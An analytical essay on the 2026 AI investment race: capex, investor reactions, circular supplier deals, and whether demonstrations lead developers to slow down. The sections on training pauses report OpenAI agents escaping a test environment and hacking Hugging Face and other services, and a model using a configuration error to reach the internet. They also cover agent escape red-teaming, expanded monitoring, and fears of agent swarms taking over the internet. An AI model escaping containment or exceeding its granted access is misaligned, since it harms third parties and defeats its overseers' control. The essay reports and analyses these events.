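Executives mostly say they are responding to customers. In October 2026, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company's cloud business could grow more than 40% in each of the next two years, and called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity. Google can point to its backlog, the value of signed contracts that it hasn't yet recorded as revenue, which nearly doubled in the first quarter of 2026 to over $460 billion.

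Meta's reasons are less tied to customers. In April, Mark Zuckerberg told analysts that Meta didn't have "a very precise plan" for each of its AI products. Meta is spending up to $145 billion without such a plan, so it can't be relying only on sales data. Zuckerberg might have been following his rivals, or he might have been very confident in AI, as he was in virtual reality before most other companies spent much on it.

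Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, made the best-known statement about underinvesting in July 2024, when he told analysts that it was a dramatically greater risk for Google than overinvesting. He added that Google could use any extra capacity elsewhere in its business, so his argument wasn't only about rivals.

A rival's model could still lead a firm to spend more, even if the firm's forecast of demand doesn't change. Suppose, as an invented example, that turning away a customer costs a cloud company three times as much as leaving the same capacity idle. The company should then build enough to meet demand in three cases out of four, which is well above its middle forecast. Now suppose a rival launches an impressive model, and the company concludes that customers it turns away will never come back. If a shortage now costs nine times as much as idle capacity, the company should build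 enough to meet demand in nine cases out of ten.

Public statements probably can't show how common imitation is. An executive who wants shareholders to approve of a larger budget will talk about customers and opportunity rather than admit to copying a competitor. So the absence of statements like "we raised our budget because Google did" is only weak evidence against imitation, and talk of customer demand is only weak evidence that revenue explains the spending.

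### How investors reacted

Investors didn't reward budgets just for being larger. The table shows how share prices moved after several announcements. City AM's *Big Tech results* covers April 2026, and Finance.ua's *Alphabet увеличит расходы на ИИ до $205 млрд* covers July.

| Date | Firm | Capex guidance | Growth in cloud revenue | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Alphabet | Raised to $91–93 billion | 34% | +2.5% |
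| October 2025 | Meta | Narrowed to $70–72 billion | No cloud business | −11% |
| April 2026 | Alphabet | Raised by $10 billion | 63% | +6.6% |
| April 2026 | Meta | Raised by $10 billion | No cloud business | More than −6% |
| July 2026 | Alphabet | Raised to $195–205 billion | 82% | −5% |

The clearest comparison is from April, when Alphabet and Meta raised their budgets by the same amount on the same day. City AM attributes investors' different reactions to Google's cloud business, which was already earning money from AI. Meta's revenue had also grown 33%, but it had no cloud customers paying for its data centers. In July, Alphabet's shares fell despite 82% growth in Google's cloud revenue, though its search advertising revenue was slightly below expectations.

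If showing off scale made it cheaper for companies to raise money, their shares should tend to rise when they announce larger budgets. These few cases suggest that investors want to see sales, and want to see more of them as budgets grow. Meta's shares fell 11% in October 2025, but the company still gave guidance for a much larger budget in January and raised it again in April. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can ignore other shareholders more easily than most chief executives can.

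Large companies may have to consider investors' views more in the future. In 2020, Google could have paid for a $1 billion training run without asking anyone. By the third quarter of 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google and Meta were each spending more cash than their businesses brought in. The four firms' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, totaled $62 billion over the previous year, down 70% from the year before. The Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, expects firms to rely more on debt (*Financing the AI boom*, 2026). If it is right, lenders' beliefs about AI will affect even the largest firms' budgets, and demonstrations that change those beliefs will matter more than they did in 2020.

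### Models of an investment race

Several economists have modeled how a race affects spending. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper also from the Bank for International Settlements, describes firms competing for a few dominant positions. Each firm counts the revenue it takes from rivals as a gain, although the industry gains nothing from it, so together they invest too much. Using company accounts and disclosed deals, the paper estimates that investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, or about three times if demand for AI is less sensitive to price.

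Epoch AI says large cloud companies' capex has been growing 70% a year. At that rate, spending 50% more is equal to about nine months of growth, and spending three times as much is equal to about two years. These figures don't estimate how much demonstrations add, because rivalry would lead to overinvestment even if each firm had to guess what the others were spending. The excess is also a one-time increase unless it keeps getting larger.

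Fortune (2026) describes a similar analysis by economists at the same institution, in which competition drives up capital spending while the sector's total payoff, net of investment, falls and could become negative. They warn that disappointing returns could then lead to a sudden withdrawal of financing and a long slump in investment. A race can therefore speed up spending at first but make a later fall deeper.

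Some accounts of the AI race imply that firms would invest heavily whatever their rivals showed. Goswami (2026), in *The AI Investment Cycle*, argues that investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm. If Goswami means "dominant" in the game-theory sense, the best choice whatever the other players do, a firm would invest heavily whether or not it could see its rivals' budgets. In the model in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), returns rise so steeply with an AI model's ability that firms invest as much as they can afford. A rival's launch could then raise a firm's spending only if it led someone to lend the firm more.

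*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) makes a weaker claim, under which demonstrations could have more influence. It describes the capital spending of large cloud companies as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers and partnerships with AI developers. Suppose a data center costs $100 billion, lasts five years and has to earn its investors 10% a year. It then needs to bring in about $30 billion a year after running costs. If it brings in only $20 billion, it looks like a bad investment. But building it is still worthwhile if the company would otherwise lose $15 billion of its existing yearly profit to a rival. A demonstration that made the rival look more dangerous could persuade the company to build.

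These models all assume some form of competition and work out what follows. They can show that a race could explain spending on this scale, but not that firms are responding to what their rivals display.

*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) measures how strongly each firm's share price moved with AI-related market news up to September 2025, then compares this with the growth of the firm's capital spending over the next three quarters. Capital spending grew faster at firms whose shares were more sensitive to AI news. When the study controlled for industry and other characteristics, the coefficient fell only slightly, from 10.8 to 9.2, but the relationship with research and development spending disappeared.

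This fits shared expectations well, because investors and managers may simply have agreed about which firms would benefit from AI. It also fits imitation, because firms more exposed to AI have more to fear from AI rivals. The study wasn't designed to distinguish between the two explanations.

### When suppliers pay their own customers

Some of the demand that rivals see comes from circular deals like Amazon's with Anthropic, in which a cloud company or chip maker invests in an AI developer that is also its customer. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes how the cloud company then records the developer's spending as revenue, while the developer's higher training costs help justify a higher valuation in its next funding round.

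Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, and the developer signs a contract to buy $10 billion of computing power from the cloud company. The cloud company's backlog grows by $10 billion. A rival that sees the larger backlog may conclude that demand is strong and build more data centers, although nobody outside the deal has paid anything. The cloud company's stake in the developer can also rise in value. Finance.ua reports that Alphabet's investments, including its shares in Anthropic and SpaceX, gained almost $100 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

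Rivals could more easily discount deals in which suppliers fund developers' compute if they knew the terms. According to Quartz (2026), the Bank for International Settlements found that companies often disclose these terms poorly, and warned that firms might pledge the same assets to several lenders. Outsiders may therefore mistake one investment for independent evidence of demand. This is one of the more plausible ways that publicizing deals could increase spending beyond what customer demand justifies, but the size of the effect depends on how many developers could have paid for their compute without their suppliers' money.

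*The End of the Foundation Model Era* goes further and claims that high training costs served to keep the cycle going and were never technically necessary. This is hard to accept because developers that paid for their own compute also trained large models, and scaling laws gave them a technical reason to do so.

### Telling imitation from shared expectations

A firm imitates if it raises its budget because a rival did. If firms share expectations, each would have raised its budget anyway, because all of them see the same customer demand, test results and component prices. Capex rises at all of them in both cases, so yearly totals can't separate the two. The following observations could:

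| What happens | If firms imitate | If firms share expectations |
|---|---|---|
| A rival spends more because it gets a tax break or a cheap loan | Others spend more too | Others don't react |
| A rival cuts its budget because a building is late | Others cut back | Others don't react |
| A rival trains a large model in secret | Others don't react until they learn of it | Others scale up on their own schedule |
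| Researchers account for each firm's own customer orders | Rivals' budgets still predict its spending | Rivals' budgets add little |

Budget changes unrelated to AI demand are especially useful for testing this, because they give rivals no separate reason to change their own budgets. In October 2026, for example, Microsoft lowered its spending guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount that month. But $5 billion is only about 3% of Microsoft's budget, and rivals would have had no time to respond, so this case doesn't show whether firms react to each other's spending.

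An event study could make better use of ordinary announcements. Researchers would measure how far a firm's announced budget differed from what analysts expected. They would check whether its direct rivals raised their budgets over the next few quarters by more than firms that were equally exposed to AI but served different customers. This difference from expectations has to be large, and researchers have to remove the effect of component prices, which can raise everyone's budget at once.

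Even if a firm clearly spends more in response to a rival's larger budget, it might do so because it fears losing customers or because it infers that the rival has seen strong demand. Such inferences should matter less to a firm with good sales data of its own, while fear of losing customers should matter to it at least as much as to other firms. Internal documents would be better evidence than either comparison, particularly budget drafts from just before and just after a rival's announcement. Companies rarely publish these, but court cases sometimes reveal them, as Brockman's testimony did with OpenAI's compute budget for 2026.

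## Whether demonstrations also lead to restraint

A demonstration can also lead people to spend less on training or delay it. An expensive model may disappoint, AI agents may do something that alarms their developer, and the public may object to powerful models or to the data centers they require. If these reactions are strong enough, visible scaling slows the growth of training compute.

### When a large model disappoints

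Transformer reported that many people found GPT-4.5 underwhelming in early 2025, and OpenAI then used less training compute for GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes the reduction mainly to better post-training and the rush to compete, so GPT-4.5's reception was at most part of the cause.

GPT-5's training run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 beats GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, including one of PhD-level science questions. That gives other developers a reason to consider smaller runs too.

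GPT-5 probably used less than half of the 10^27 FLOP that the pattern of earlier generations implied. It used less than GPT-4.5, and no known run has gone much above 5 × 10^26 FLOP. When compute grows 5x a year, halving a run's compute offsets about five months of growth. But one developer's restraint lowers the frontier only if no rival trains a larger model, and xAI released Grok 4, which had the largest known training run, five months after GPT-4.5.

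Disappointing revenue would do more to slow compute growth than a disappointing model. Bengio and colleagues expect the next generation of training runs to cost $1–10 billion, while many businesses are struggling to adopt AI. They warn that if these investments don't produce revenue, companies may cut them sharply, which would substantially slow compute growth.

Growth of 5x a year would multiply training compute by about 3,000 in five years. If budgets stopped growing after two years and only price-performance kept improving, at 1.49x a year, compute would multiply by only about 80 over the same five years. Revenue hadn't faltered by late 2026, when Anthropic's was still growing 47% in a quarter. But investors might pull back before sales weaken, because in Caballero's model a loss of confidence alone can end a boom.

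### The training pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also hacked four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Around the same time, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be able to attack well-protected systems without human guidance.

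OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of post-training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The company held back its largest planned reinforcement-learning run for longer, but smaller training runs continued. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the large run restarted on August 28, once new security requirements were in place, while some small experiments stayed on hold.

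OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems, and it fixed the previously unknown flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on October 1. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days.

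Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the trained parameters) from theft. The delay was still under way in early December. In a passage of his essay quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Dario Amodei dates the delay from November to January and denies that any incident caused it. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that smaller-scale research continues and that Anthropic will extend the delay if its security isn't good enough by January.

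The last column below assumes that compute would otherwise grow 5x a year and that each pause delays all later runs by its full length. After a six-week pause, compute on any later date is therefore 5^(−42/365), or 83%, of what it would have been without the pause.

| Work held back | Length | Compute on a later date |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on models for release (summer) | Two weeks | 6% lower |
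| OpenAI, largest planned reinforcement-learning run (until August 28) | At most about five weeks | Up to 15% lower |
| OpenAI, reinforcement learning on frontier models (September 20 to October 1) | 11 days | 5% lower |
| Anthropic, pre-training of its next model (November to January) | At least six weeks | At least 17% lower |

OpenAI didn't publish the date it put the largest run on hold. The five weeks run from July 21 to the restart. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

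These effects are smaller than that of OpenAI's decision to keep GPT-5's training run modest, and far too small to detect in estimates that can be off by a factor of three. They may also be overstated, because a delayed run can end up larger than planned. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing fourfold a year, and if its capacity grows as fast, a run that starts six weeks late can use about 17% more computing power.

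The new safeguards could set training back more than the pauses. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. Reinforcement learning involves a lot of inference because the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored. If a run consisted entirely of monitored inference, OpenAI would need 1.2 times as much compute for the same training, an increase equivalent to about six weeks of growth. The extra compute use continues after training resumes, but it reduces the growth rate only if monitoring takes a rising share of compute.

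### What the developers reacted to

None of these pauses was a response to the amount of compute in a training run. OpenAI cited an incident and a model's skill at hacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the Hugging Face attack and AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He wants developers to improve their models' capabilities more slowly but says this doesn't mean halting training. A developer could follow his advice and still use more compute every year, for example by running longer safety training and tests.

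An earlier call for restraint was closer to a reaction to scale. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments", which asked developers for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Elon Musk signed it, and his company xAI later trained Grok 4. The letter had no visible effect on the growth of training compute. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them.

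Agents that broke into other companies' systems therefore affected training more than the prospect of larger models did. More training compute tends to make models more capable, and more capable models can do more damage, so alarm might grow as compute does. A funder who already believes in scaling, by contrast, learns less from each new success.

The pauses of 2026 also followed incidents that did little harm. Amodei writes that the Hugging Face attack hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage, but he worries that within 6–12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. A disaster like that might stop training for much longer than six weeks. The short pauses so far aren't good evidence of how developers or governments would respond to such a disaster.

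### Whether restraint spreads

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good safety practices spread from one company to another, a process he calls the "Race to the Top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

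Amodei also admits that this strategy has a drawback. He says a leading company has more influence over its rivals' safety practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Here the head of a leading developer directly states part of the feedback view, but he doesn't say how large the effect is or whether it works through compute.

In 2026, AI companies copied each other's promises about oversight more readily than they copied pauses. When OpenAI paused training in August, Anthropic said that its own most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Amodei promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI that day, as Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports. When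 Amodei announced the delay in November, Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than humans an AI system could become. Their proposal doesn't commit OpenAI to delaying a training run of its own.

Competition is an obvious reason for the difference. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that works with evaluators loses little of its lead, while one that pauses gives its rivals time to catch up. He therefore wants Congress to set rules for everyone, including a speed limit on using AI to build its own successors. Anthropic has started by waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model in research on making future models more capable. This rule restricts how researchers use a finished model, so its effect on training compute is at most indirect.

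Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks all this falls well short. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate such an agreement. A pause of several years would reduce training compute far more than anything the companies have done. If compute would otherwise grow 5x a year, each year of delay would leave it at a fifth of what it would have been.

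### Spending during the pauses

The pauses don't seem to have reduced anyone's spending plans. In October, after both of OpenAI's pauses and Amodei's first essay, the four largest cloud companies' capital spending guidance for 2026 was almost the same as in July, and they expected to spend more in 2027. Microsoft lowered its guidance, but it did so because of late deliveries.

Contracts help explain this, because a developer that has promised to pay for chips owes the money whether or not it uses them for the planned run. It therefore has good reason to use them for something else, such as serving customers or running smaller experiments. A pause of a few weeks is also short compared with the two years it takes to build a large data center.

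The delay didn't deter investors either. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post by Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to investors in its prospectus on October 26. Investors still bought more than $80 billion of its shares in November. When Amodei announced the delay more prominently on November 30, the shares rose about 7%, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

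The post also argues that outsiders can't verify the delay, because Anthropic is the only source for both the original date and the new one. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Even if investors believed the delay was real, they may have seen it as a minor setback, or as a sign that the next model would be worth stealing. An alarming model is usually also a capable one, so the same demonstration can lead a developer to pause and investors to offer it more money.

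OpenAI's decision in September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra could reduce spending in a different way, by delaying sales that would help pay for the next model. Holding back a finished model doesn't save any of the compute used to train it. But if developers regularly had to hold back their best models, the delayed revenue could slow compute growth.

### Compute thresholds and local limits

Some laws do base developers' obligations on training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Its developer must test the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents.

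Neither law caps training compute. Grok 4 used about 50 times the European threshold, so a developer can't avoid the rules by making a frontier model slightly smaller. The rules could slow scaling by making runs more expensive, but probably not by much. If compliance cost $10 million (an invented figure), it would add 2% to the cost of a $500 million run, equivalent to four or five days of growth in training compute.

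A smaller developer has more reason to stay just below a threshold, and fixed thresholds will cover more of these developers as compute grows. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that 103–306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45–148 will exceed 10^26. The forecast extrapolates from past trends in compute, so it can't show whether the laws will change those trends.

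Opposition to data centers is also a reaction to scale, although residents object to the power, water and land the buildings use rather than to the amount of computation. This opposition is likely to grow as the sites get larger and more numerous. An approval pause, such as the one in Texas in August 2026, would mostly affect training compute around 2028, because the largest projects approved in 2026 would be ready then.

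Suppose a developer has 2 gigawatts of capacity and plans to add 4 more in a year, but the sites for a fifth of the new capacity lose their approval. It ends the year with 5.2 gigawatts instead of 6, so its capacity grows 2.6x instead of 3x. The developer can make up the difference later if it finds other sites, and it can split a training run between locations, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5. Local limits could slow growth for years only if they were so widespread that developers ran out of other places to build.
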